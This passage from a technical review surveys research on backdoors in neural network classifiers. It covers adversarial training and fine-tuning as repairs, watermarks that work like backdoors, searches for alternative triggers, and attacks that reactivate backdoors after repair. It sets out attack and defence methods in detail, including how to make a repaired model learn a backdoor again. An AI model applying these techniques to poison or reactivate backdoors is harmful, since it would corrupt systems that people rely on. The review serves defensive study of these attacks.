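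A developer who trains on untrusted data doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao's team combined PGD at 2/255 with spatial perturbations in a method called composite adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 5.46%, though one blended trigger still had an ASR of 22.88%, and clean accuracy fell by about 20 points. Gao's team doesn't report these models' accuracy on adversarial examples, and the colour budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one.

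Gao's team also tried to design poison that would survive adversarial training, but its attack success rate stayed below 3%. This is weak evidence of safety because the same attack reached at most 48.68% even against ordinary training. The team attributes the failure to the difficulty of the attacker's optimization problem, and a better attacker might solve it.

Grond, a backdoor presented in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), doesn't fit the division between patches and faint whole-image triggers. It is designed to leave no conspicuous neurons in the model. Its trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, but adversarial training didn't lower the ASR in ResNet-18, VGG16 or DenseNet-121 networks on CIFAR-10, even though it greatly raised their robust accuracy. A model can evidently resist the perturbations that PGD finds and still respond to a planted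 one.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own adversarial examples

A defender who receives a finished backdoored model no longer has to contend with poisoned pictures in the data. *Towards Unified Robustness* uses this in a procedure that its authors call adversarial fine-tuning:

1. The defender collects clean pictures with correct labels, about 5% as many as in the training set.
2. He runs untargeted PGD on each picture against the backdoored model. Many of the altered pictures should land in the target class, if the model behaves like those in which Niu and colleagues counted the results.
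3. He fine-tunes the model on the altered pictures with their original labels. If PGD turned a truck into a "bird" by activating the backdoor, this step weakens the connection between the backdoor and "bird".
4. He fine-tunes once more on the unaltered pictures to recover clean accuracy.

Step 3 is roughly like training the model on correctly labeled pictures from every class with the trigger added. The trigger then no longer predicts "bird", and the training data no longer has mislabeled pictures that link it to that label.

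Across five triggers on CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.0% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8%. In the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 8.7% and clean accuracy to 89.6%, so most of the drop in ASR didn't require adversarial examples. They made a much clearer difference on ten classes from ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 95.84% for the patch trigger and 63.56% for the sinusoidal stripe, compared with 1.69% and 0.70% after adversarial fine-tuning.

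The success with the patch is a little puzzling. PGD can't produce a solid patch within its perturbation budget, and in vision transformers its perturbations hardly activated the patch's internal signal. Perhaps they resemble the patch more closely in these convolutional networks. Or perhaps adversarial fine-tuning changes the network so much that it disrupts the backdoor even when the adversarial examples don't use it. One could test this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the adversarial examples that reached the target class and another on an equal number that didn't. If only the first copy lost the backdoor, it would be much more convincing that the removal depends on the examples' resemblance to the trigger.

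Niu's full method repeats the procedure and also handles data that isn't entirely clean. After each round it averages the new weights $\theta$ into a second model $\eta$, called the teacher:

$$\eta^{t+1} = \alpha\,\eta^t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t+1}.$$

The defender then gives every picture to both the teacher and the original backdoored model. The original model classifies a stamped truck as a bird, while the teacher increasingly classifies it as a truck, so the defender flags pictures on which the two strongly disagree. A separate data filter, SPECTRE, flags others. Together they found 499 of 500 patched pictures, compared with 455 for an earlier version that used only disagreement. The defender removes the flagged pictures from the clean set and trains the model to do worse at predicting their poisoned labels. As the backdoor fades, the PGD examples increasingly exploit the model's ordinary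 weaknesses, and the procedure becomes normal adversarial training.

### One pattern for all pictures

A fixed trigger, like a universal perturbation, works on many pictures. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore search for one pattern $\delta$ that causes errors on all the clean pictures at once, and train the model to resist it:

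$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} H(\delta,\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the model's average loss on the correct labels after the defender adds the pattern $\delta$ to every clean picture, and $C$ limits the size of $\delta$.

The obvious approach, alternating between finding a universal perturbation and training on it, is unreliable. When Zeng's team ran this 20 times on a model with a patch backdoor, the attack success rate fell erratically and differed widely between runs. They attribute this partly to the standard algorithm for universal perturbations, which adds up the perturbations for individual pictures, and these can cancel each other. They also say the usual training step is justified only if the search has found the worst possible pattern, which it rarely has.

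Their method, I-BAU, adds a correction for the way the pattern would change as the weights change:

$$\nabla\psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + (\nabla_\theta \delta)^{T}\,\nabla_\delta H.$$

The first term on the right side is the ordinary training gradient. If the search had reached a peak of the loss, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be zero and the correction would vanish. I-BAU's formula for $\nabla_\theta\delta$ is exact only at such a peak, so elsewhere the correction is approximate. Zeng et al. argue that I-BAU tolerates some error, as other methods based on second derivatives do. In their experiments, the ASR fell faster and more smoothly than with simple alternation.

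On a small VGG network, I-BAU with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of seven single-target triggers from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%. The I-BAU paper treats 10% as chance. Clean accuracy fell from about 85% to 82–84%. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU lowered the ASR of a watermark trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.92% to 76.9%.

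### Errors shared with the backdoored model

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, go back to a separate perturbation for each picture but select which adversarial examples to train on. They keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model $f_{\text{bd}}$ beside the model under repair, $f_\theta$. An adversarial example is shared if both models give it the same wrong label:

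$$f_\theta(x+\delta) = f_{\text{bd}}(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

Suppose a stamped truck still counts as a "bird" after some repair. The original model also calls it a bird, so the picture is a shared adversarial example, provided that the trigger fits in the allowed set of perturbations. Any part of the backdoor that still works must lie among these shared examples. This leads to the bound

$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

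$R_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class, and $R_{\text{adversarial}}$ is the share of pictures on which some allowed perturbation causes an error. $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts only shared errors on pictures where the trigger originally worked, but it counts any error on the rest. A defender can therefore reduce the backdoor without removing every adversarial weakness, and so lower clean accuracy less.

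The condition about the allowed set seems to matter for WaNet. Wei's team let PGD change each colour value by up to 0.2 of the full range, more than six times the usual budget. The largest change WaNet made to each picture averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where the method removed the backdoor, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where it failed. But a white corner patch also changes dark pixels by much more than 0.2, and the method cut that trigger's ASR to 1.53% on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. So repair can work even when the conditions of the proof aren't met.

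For a shared example, the method accepts either a correct label from the repaired model or a wrong label that differs from the original model's. A low ASR can therefore hide remaining damage. After repair of the sinusoidal-stripe backdoor on CIFAR-10, only 1.67% of triggered pictures were assigned to the target class, but only 57.96% were labeled correctly, and about 40% went to another wrong class. An attacker can no longer use the stripe to control the label, but it still causes many errors. A benign model might also misclassify some striped pictures, so the backdoor may not be responsible for all of these errors.

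### How the repair methods compare

Niu et al. and Wei et al. each tested I-BAU alongside their own methods, using PreAct-ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair and the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Trigger | Niu's progressive method | I-BAU, tested by Niu | I-BAU, tested by Wei | Shared unlearning, tested by Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
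| BadNets patch | 1.4%, −1.3 | 9.1%, −6.1 | 1.2%, −2.2 | 1.5%, −2.0 |
| Blended image | 0.6%, −2.6 | 16.6%, −4.5 | 14.0%, −4.8 | 6.1%, −2.5 |
| Sinusoidal stripe | 0.3%, −2.3 | 4.5%, −5.7 | 1.3%, +1.4 | 1.7%, +4.1 |
| Input-dependent | 0.5%, −2.3 | 2.0%, −7.6 | 63.4%, −0.4 | 1.3%, +0.9 |

Niu's method gives the lowest attack success rate in three of the four rows, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Niu's method used 10% of the training data, some of it poisoned, while the others used 5%, all of it clean. The backdoored models also came from different laboratories. In Wei's tests, the model with the stripe trigger had a clean accuracy of only 84.48% before repair, which left room for fine-tuning to improve it.

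The two columns for I-BAU show why small differences in such tables should be treated with caution. For the input-dependent trigger, Wei's team report an ASR of 63.4% after repair, while Niu's team report 2.0%. Wei's team expect I-BAU to struggle with this trigger because it looks for a single pattern, whereas the trigger changes from picture to picture. Niu's result suggests that this isn't always a problem, although their version of I-BAU lost seven more points of clean accuracy and may have changed the model more. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU did badly even with fixed triggers, leaving an ASR of 98.31% for the patch and 92.96% for the blended image.

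The repaired models' robustness to adversarial examples is harder to compare. Niu's team report that robust accuracy rises over successive rounds of their method and ends well above that of their earlier version. Zeng's team evaluate I-BAU by clean accuracy and ASR. Wei's team use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of *triggered* pictures that the model labels correctly. A model could score well on that measure and still misclassify every picture perturbed by PGD. The evidence that one procedure can improve both kinds of robustness therefore comes mainly from Niu's method.

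### Watermarks that work like backdoors

A model's owner may plant a backdoor as a watermark, to prove that a copy is stolen. In 2018 Yossi Adi and co-authors proposed training a network to give secret, arbitrary labels to a small set of unusual pictures. An independently trained model is unlikely to give the same labels, so a suspect model that does is probably a copy. For the owner, a method that removes backdoors is an attack on the watermark.

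Adversarial training can conflict with such a watermark. Suppose the owner wants the model to classify a truck with a faint secret pattern $t$ as a "bird", and no value in $t$ exceeds the adversarial budget $\varepsilon$. The watermark then requires $f(x+t) = \text{bird}$, while full robustness within the budget requires $f(x+t) = \text{truck}$. No model can satisfy both for the same picture. A solid patch exceeds the budget, so it causes no such contradiction. The results of Weng and her co-authors suggest that adversarial training might even help the model learn the patch if the owner adds it only to correctly labeled birds.

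In 2022, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan paired methods for proving ownership of a model or dataset with differentially private training and with protection against adversarial examples, and found that several of the pairs conflicted. An owner who tests a watermark on an ordinary model can't assume that it will work as well in an adversarially trained one, or that the model will stay as robust once the watermark is added.

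A thief has the advantage of working on a finished model. Zeng's team used I-BAU to remove the trigger with 100 clean pictures. If it worked as well on an owner's watermark, the thief would lose only about eight points of clean accuracy. But Zeng's team tested ordinary triggers, and a watermark built on a few memorized pictures might respond differently.

In 2024, Grzegorz Głuch and co-authors formalized the tension by describing watermarks and adversarial defences as games between two players with limited computing power. Their watermark lets a model's owner produce inputs that look like ordinary data but that a stolen model gets wrong, even after the thief has tried to repair it. Someone who trained a model independently could answer them correctly. An adversarial defence lets the other player either answer such inputs correctly or recognize them as an attack.

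They prove that almost every classification task allows a watermark, a defence, or both. The exceptions are tasks with a transferable attack, an efficient way to produce inputs that look ordinary and fool every efficient defender. They construct such a task using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and show that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a cryptographic tool. The theorem concerns what is possible for a task in principle, so it doesn't imply that PGD training will remove a given watermark.

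## Other perturbations that activate a planted backdoor

An outsider who has the model but doesn't know the planted trigger could search for a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. Researchers call such a pattern an alternative trigger. Most descriptions of backdoors nevertheless assume that only the attacker can use one, because nobody else knows the planted trigger.

It is hard to check whether a pattern activates the same backdoor as the planted trigger, because targeted attacks usually succeed on undefended benign models too. Planting a trigger exposes a model to outsiders only if it gives them something they couldn't get from a benign model, so experiments have to run the same attacks on benign models.

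### Patches copied from a smoothed classifier

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) considers an outsider who has the trained classifier and some test images, but not the trigger or the training data.

A picture with the trigger on it is itself an adversarial example if the budget is large enough to include the trigger, so a search for adversarial examples might turn the trigger up. In an ordinary network, a person would rarely recognize it, because the gradients are noisy and PGD mostly produces speckle. Sun and colleagues therefore attacked a smoothed version of the classifier:

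$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier adds strong random noise $\delta$ to the picture, passes it through a denoising network $D$, and classifies the result with the original model $f$. It repeats this with fresh noise and gives the most common answer. This process removes fine speckle, so an attack has to change larger shapes and colours.

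The budget also differed from the usual one. It limited the perturbation's total length (its L2 norm), mostly to 20 or 60, rather than the change to each colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a length of 20 is enough to change every value in a 30-by-30-pixel patch by about 0.38, while the usual limit of 8/255 allows about 0.03. This attack could therefore produce something like a solid patch, which ordinary PGD can't.

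When the researchers attacked poisoned classifiers this way, dense spots of colour stood out in many of the altered pictures. A person cropped one of these spots or made a plain patch in its main colour, and the researchers pasted the patch onto other test pictures. The table gives the share of these patched pictures that classifiers for two or five ImageNet classes assigned to the target class. The hidden-trigger attack keeps the visible trigger out of the training pictures, and the clean-label attack is the one by Turner and colleagues.

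| Backdoor | Classes | Planted trigger | Patch chosen by a person | Patch cropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The chosen patch succeeded more often than the planted trigger in all six models. It also outperformed MESA, a 2019 automatic method that models the range of patterns that work on a classifier. MESA's patterns succeeded 36–65% of the time.

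The comparison slightly overstates how well the patches work relative to the planted triggers. In the five-class BadNets model, at least, the figure is for the best of several patches, while there was only one planted trigger. The planted triggers were also weak, with success rates of 59–75%, which is low for a backdoor. For BadNets and the hidden trigger, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. That layer could only connect the target class to features the network already had, such as a strong red or blue, so other patches with the same colours would work too. If a backdoor were trained into the whole network, fewer other patches might activate it.

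Results on TrojAI, a public collection of benign and poisoned classifiers, make this explanation less likely to be complete. The researchers didn't know the exact triggers for these classifiers. They sampled 20 poisoned classifiers from each of four rounds, excluding those whose triggers were image filters. Their patches succeeded 98.8% of the time on average in the easiest round and 82.2% in the hardest.

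Some of these patches may be rough copies of the planted trigger. In a series of models with triggers of different colours, the spots mostly matched the trigger's colour, except when the trigger was random noise. A classifier for pandas and airplanes provides a better example of an alternative trigger. Its planted trigger was black and white, colours that also occur in pandas, and no clear spots appeared. However, two noisy patches cropped from more heavily altered pictures looked nothing like the planted trigger and succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger. An outsider can use a rough copy just as well as an alternative trigger, so the distinction hardly matters in practice.

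### The same method on benign models

On benign ImageNet classifiers, Sun and colleagues saw no obvious spots with a budget of 20. With a budget of 60 they found some candidates, but the patches caused few errors. The clearest comparison comes from a study with 15 people who knew some machine learning but not backdoors. Five of them used the smoothed classifier to examine 50 TrojAI models, and their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on benign ones. They correctly judged whether a model was poisoned 89% of the time.

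Another five people worked with ordinary adversarial examples, made without smoothing. Their patches still succeeded 80% of the time on poisoned models and 5% of the time on benign ones, so smoothing helped but wasn't essential.

This is good evidence that a patch backdoor can expose a model to people who don't know the trigger. But for their own attacks on two benign TrojAI models, the researchers report only that the models still classified more than half of the patched pictures correctly, so nearly half could have been misclassified. Someone who optimizes an adversarial patch directly, without copying it from an altered picture, can also fool benign models. The experiments show that poisoned models are much easier to control with a crude method than benign ones.

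The method doesn't extend directly to warps, blended images or filters, because these can't be cropped out of a picture. The method also depends on a person's judgment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experience may have biased their choice of patches, which is partly why they ran the study with other people.

### When does a perturbation count as an alternative trigger?

In 2026, Abad and colleagues made a broader claim, which covers warps and blended images as well as patches. They split a network into a feature extractor $\varphi$ and a final classifier $g$. An alternative trigger is then any transformation $\pi'$ that differs from the planted trigger but still moves pictures into the same "backdoor region" of feature space. The formula for this is

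$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g(\varphi(\pi'(x))) = y_t\right] \text{ is large},$$

where $y_t$ is the backdoor's target class.

The formula is weaker than the verbal definition, because it only requires the model to output the target class. Whether the two agree depends on the definition of the backdoor region. Abad and colleagues first define it as some part of the feature space that $g$ assigns to the target class, and later as all of that space. Under the later definition, photographs of real birds lie in the backdoor region of a model whose target class is "bird". A benign model also has such a region for every class, and any perturbation that reliably moves inputs into a class is an alternative trigger.

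Their argument that alternative triggers must exist assumes that most small random changes to a triggered picture leave it in the target class, and that most small random changes to a clean picture leave its label alone. They say this robustness is compatible with a faint trigger, itself a small change that flips the label, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all small changes can be harmless while a few are not. That is right, but it is equally true of benign networks, which mostly tolerate random noise and still have adversarial examples.

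The rest of the argument concerns the last layer. Let $d$ be the backdoor direction, here computed from the features and scaled to length 1. Let $w_t$ be the weights that compute the target class's score. If a perturbation shifts a picture's features by $d_x$, the target's score rises by

$$w_t \cdot d_x = \hat{w}_t \cdot d_x + v_t\,(d \cdot d_x),$$

where $v_t$ is the part of $w_t$ along $d$ and $\hat{w}_t$ is the rest. Abad and colleagues assume that $v_t$ is large and that the first term on the right is small. Any perturbation that moves the features along $d$ then favours the target class. They add that a network compresses its input, so many different perturbations should produce the same shift.

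The network does compress its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and the feature layer has 512, so very small changes along at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space leave the features unchanged. Adding any of these changes to a perturbation gives another perturbation with almost the same effect. But a benign network of the same design compresses its input just as much, and it also has a feature direction that raises the "bird" score, such as the direction from the average truck's features to the average bird's.

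This is an informal argument about what would happen if a perturbation moved the features along $d$, although the paper's abstract describes it as a proof that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. The argument gives no reason why such a perturbation should fit within a particular budget, or why backdoor training should make one easier to find.

### Moving the features along the backdoor direction

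Abad and colleagues tested the backdoor direction in a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor by adding it in steps to the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images, without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's full shift and nearly 100% at the full shift. The probability varied widely between images, mostly from 0.3 to 0.7 of the shift.

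These numbers confirm that the direction leads to the target class, but they could hardly have come out otherwise. The features come from the layer just before the final linear one. If $z_j$ is the original score of class $j$, then after a fraction $\alpha$ of a shift of length $s$ the score is

$$z_j(\alpha) = z_j + \alpha s\,(w_j \cdot d).$$

The target's score lead over any other class therefore changes linearly, and converting scores to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve. The full shift moves the features to about where the trigger would, so the curve has to end near 100%. Moving a benign network's truck features to where its bird features lie would produce much the same curve for "bird".

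They also conclude that the backdoor region is concentrated, because small steps flip predictions, but sixty percent of the full shift is not obviously small. The vision-transformer experiments by Karayalçin and colleagues are better evidence that a backdoor uses such a direction, because removing the direction from the network's weights nearly disabled the trigger.

### Targeted attacks and the missing control

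The test in feature space doesn't show that an outsider can find pictures with the right features. For that, Abad and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on clean pictures. One was plain targeted PGD toward the backdoor's target class. The other, which they call a feature-guided attack, also rewards a picture for having features that point along the backdoor direction:

$$J(x) = -L(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle.$$

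The weight $\beta$ sets how much the direction $d$ counts, and $\beta = 1$ in the main tests. A real outsider couldn't run the feature-guided attack, because computing $d$ requires images with the planted trigger. The attack is designed to make sure that it uses the backdoor.

The table gives success rates on ResNet-18 with a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. In each cell, plain PGD comes first and the feature-guided attack second.

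| Dataset | BadNets patch | Blended image | WaNet warp | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9%, 99.8% | 99.7%, 99.5% | 100%, 100% | 93.6%, 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.4%, 96.3% | 95.5%, 94.2% | 99.2%, 98.7% | 82.1%, 80.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.2%, 89.5% | 98.1%, 97.5% | 96.4%, 96.3% | 68.8%, 63.4% |

Guidance never improves on plain PGD here, although the guided attack took 200 steps and plain PGD only 20. Guidance does produce features that align better with the backdoor direction, but it optimizes for that alignment. As in the last layers of the vision transformers, alignment this close to the output doesn't show that the perturbation acts through the same earlier layers and features as the trigger.

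Abad and colleagues take plain PGD's high success rates as a sign that alternative triggers are common, though they recognize that PGD may find shortcuts unrelated to the backdoor. But at a perturbation budget of 32/255, one would expect PGD to succeed against nearly any undefended benign network too, so rates close to 100% provide little information about the backdoor.

They tested benign models only by adding the planted trigger, which sent no more pictures to the target class than chance would. This shows that benign models do not respond to a trigger they never learned, but it does not establish their conclusion that benign models have no inherent backdoor region. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a targeted attack on a benign model, or an attack on a backdoored model aimed at a class other than the backdoor's target.

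Both controls would be easy to run. Attacking benign models toward class 0 would show whether planting the backdoor made that class easier to reach. Attacking the backdoored model toward each of the other classes would show whether its target is easier to reach than they are. As with untargeted attacks, the best design would also vary the backdoor's target and use budgets small enough that the attacks often fail.

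If targeted perturbations fooled benign models as easily as backdoored ones, the targeted results would reflect ordinary adversarial vulnerability. This would also weaken the advice that defenders can detect a backdoor by finding any perturbation that activates the backdoor region, because they would find one in benign models too. If clearly smaller perturbations were enough to fool backdoored models, planting a trigger would have made those models more vulnerable to attackers who don't know the trigger. Neither result would show which mechanism inside the network a particular perturbation works through.

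The results at 8/255 partly substitute for these controls. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain targeted PGD succeeded on 91.5% of pictures against the model with the blended trigger, 50.6% with the warp, 34.5% with the patch and 10.7% with the input-dependent trigger. The four models share an architecture and a target class, so a class that is naturally easy to reach can't explain the spread. The blended backdoor may have brought the target class closer. But the patch trigger worked on 99.6% of pictures and left the class fairly hard to reach with PGD, so a strong backdoor doesn't necessarily help an attacker who doesn't know the trigger. Chance differences between training runs could account for part of the spread.

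### Perturbations against repaired models

Defenders usually judge a repair by the planted trigger's ASR. Several groups have found that a repaired model can pass this test and still predict the target class when someone adds a suitable perturbation.

Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN, the fine-tuning method based on perturbed weights, and with Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a model to imitate a clean one. Afterwards, the planted triggers worked on 8–21% of pictures, but feature-guided perturbations still sent 74–87% of pictures to the target class after BAN and 63–85% after distillation. They conclude that the backdoor survives in the features, but again they did not attack a benign model.

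They also fine-tuned backdoored models on the guided perturbations, with correct labels. For the patch, blended and warping backdoors on CIFAR-10, the same perturbations still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers think this is because the attack draws on a broad backdoor subspace. A simpler explanation is that briefly fine-tuning a network on precomputed adversarial examples doesn't make it robust, whether it is backdoored or benign.

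Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) did include benign models in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. With full access to the model, they computed a single perturbation and added it to all pictures that already carried the planted trigger. The table gives the share of these pictures that the models classified as the target class, averaged over triggers and, for the repaired models, over repair methods.

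| Network and dataset | Benign models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% |

Repaired models are more vulnerable than benign ones in every row, so the repairs probably don't remove the backdoor completely. But the raw success rate can overstate how much of it remains, because the attack also works on models that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it succeeds 94% of the time on repaired models and 85% on benign ones, a gap of about nine points. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap is 31 points. Even these gaps may not be entirely due to the backdoor, because repair involves extra fine-tuning that the benign models didn't get. Putting benign models through the same repair would be a fairer control.

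Zhu and colleagues also compared the activity of backdoor neurons before and after repair, on a scale where the backdoored model scores 1 and a benign model scores 0. Many repaired models scored high even when the trigger had almost stopped working. This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems, because a repaired model inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one. Even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely, the repaired model's neurons would behave more like the backdoored model's than those of a separately trained model would.

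Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that the first version of their attack on repaired models also fooled benign ones, which they attributed to ordinary adversarial effects. They then revised the attack to penalize perturbations that worked on a stand-in for a benign model. The revised perturbations raised the ASR in repaired CIFAR-10 models by 66 points on average and rarely worked on benign models. Because the researchers selected for this difference, the result can't show how common such perturbations are, but it does show that some exploit a weakness specific to models that once had the backdoor.

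Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't use this weakness. The revised perturbations worked on pictures that already carried the trigger, but seldom changed the label of a clean picture. Zhu and colleagues also started from triggered pictures. Both results therefore concern the original attacker, who may be able to use the backdoor again after a repair.

Repaired and benign models differ most clearly after retraining. Min and colleagues briefly retrained both on data that included a few poisoned pictures. In ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, this returned the patch's ASR to 100% in models repaired by each of five published methods. The ASR stayed at 0.2% in the benign model and at about 1% in a model that they had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels.

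Abad and colleagues tried nearly the same repair with the real trigger, and their guided perturbations often remained highly effective. If those perturbations depended on the planted backdoor, the repair that best prevents a model from relearning it should have weakened them. Perhaps the two tests detect different remnants of the backdoor, or the details of the repair matter. But the results would also conflict if many of the guided perturbations were ordinary adversarial examples.

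## Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

Some perturbations that seem to reactivate a planted backdoor work almost as well on benign models. One interpretation is that benign models have backdoors too, and that adversarial examples are backdoors nobody planted.

This is a weak claim about ordinary adversarial examples, because each one is made for a single picture. If $t$ is the class the attacker wants, a successful targeted attack shows that

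$$\text{for most } x \text{ there is a small } \delta \text{ such that } f(x+\delta)=t.$$

A backdoor with a fixed trigger requires more:

$$\text{there is one } \delta \text{ such that } f(x+\delta)=t \text{ for most } x.$$

A thousand pictures of trucks could each have a perturbation that makes the model classify the picture as a bird, even if no single perturbation works on more than a few of them. The claim that unpoisoned models have backdoors is strongest for universal perturbations and adversarial patches, because a single one works on most pictures.

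### The argument from features

Even in an unpoisoned training set, many faint patterns, called non-robust features, correlate with particular classes. An attacker who poisons the data adds one more correlation, between a corner patch and the label "bird". Training rewards the model for using any pattern that predicts the labels, so the finished model treats the patch as evidence for "bird", along with many patterns that nobody planted.

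The argument leaves out how strongly the model links each pattern to a label. In dirty-label poisoning, the patch appears on trucks, frogs and ships that are all labeled "bird", so the model has to learn that the patch outweighs everything else in the picture. A faint feather texture may be more common in pictures of birds, but an unpoisoned training set contains hardly any trucks with that texture, and none labeled "bird". Nothing therefore teaches the model to let the texture outweigh a truck. Clean-label poisoning is closer to the natural case, because the patch appears only on real birds. Turner and colleagues found that a plain patch planted this way rarely worked well. An optimizer might still find a natural pattern strong enough to outweigh most objects, but this has to be tested on real models.

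### What each attacker needs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider the usual pixel-pattern backdoor worse for an attacker than a universal perturbation. Their full comparison comes down to the following:

| | Universal perturbation or patch | Backdoor planted through training data | Backdoor planted through training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The finished model, or its answers to queries | Control of some training data | Control of the code that computes the loss |
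| Changes the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requires a change to the input | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| One small pattern works on all inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can switch the model to another task | No | No | Yes |

The third column shows that a planted backdoor can do more than a universal perturbation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor that makes a text classifier rate every review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker doesn't have to change the review. Another backdoor makes a face-counting model identify particular people instead. Adversarial perturbations can also make a model perform a different task, but in the example Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite, the perturbation covers almost 90% of the image.

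So the claim that models have natural backdoors is plausible only for the simplest kind of planted backdoor, where one change to the input produces one wrong label. The fourth row of the table would be a problem for the claim even in this case, except that later searches found fairly small patterns that work on most inputs.

### A search of 56 downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for backdoors in 56 models from public collections, none known to be poisoned. Forty of the models classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed computer code. The researchers reported 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model.

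Tao, Cheng and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at a security conference in 2024, titled *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. This version leaves out the two code models but still gives a total of 315 backdoors. If each code model had at least one backdoor, the total should have fallen by at least two, unless the original count excluded those models.

Their definition doesn't mention who caused the model's response. A model $f$ that is accurate on ordinary inputs has a backdoor if there is a transformation $g$ for which

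$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f(g(x)),t)\right] \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big) \le \beta.$$

The first condition requires the model to classify the transformed pictures as $t$ with a low average loss. The second limits the size of the change, where $h$ selects what to compare, either the pixels or some features of the picture, and $\Phi$ measures the distance. This limit is a proxy for requiring that people still see the original object. The change may be visible, so the requirement is looser than for most adversarial examples.

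Any search needs some idea of what to look for, so the researchers used 20 kinds of planted backdoor as a guide, 11 for images and nine for text. For images, the search went as follows:

1. Take one kind of planted trigger and use its size as the limit $\beta$.
2. Choose a template for the change. For patches and overlays this is the same pasting formula as for a BadNets patch, but the mask can be partly transparent, and both the mask and the pattern may vary with the picture. For changes in colour or texture, a network encodes the picture as features, one added layer alters them, and a decoder turns them back into a picture.
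3. Adjust the template by gradient descent on a small set of clean pictures, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet. The objective combines the loss on the target class with a penalty $k[\Phi/\beta]^b$, which rises steeply near the size limit.
4. Measure the success rate on the whole test set, and accept the pattern as valid if it is no larger than the planted trigger.

The image triggers fall into four categories, depending on what the size limit applies to. Some of these triggers have not been described yet in this report. A dynamic trigger is a patch whose position and pattern vary from picture to picture. A composite trigger replaces half the picture with part of another one. A filter trigger imitates a photo filter, and DFST gives the picture the colours of a sunrise.

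The table gives results for patterns meant to work on pictures from every class, tested on 20 benign CIFAR-10 models. The last three columns give the number of models in which the pattern reached each success rate.

| Trigger type | What is limited | Average success | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Number of changed pixels | 88.3% | 20 | 17 | 11 |
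| Dynamic | Number of changed pixels | 83.6% | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Input-dependent | Number of changed pixels | 57.7% | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Composite | Number of changed pixels | Over 99.9% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| WaNet warp | Total pixel change | 31.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSBA | Total pixel change | 95.5% | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Blended image | Largest pixel change | 86.4% | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Reflection | Largest pixel change | 79.7% | 20 | 11 | 1 |
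| Sinusoidal stripe | Largest pixel change | 68.7% | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter | Change in features | 68.0% | 16 | 3 | 1 |
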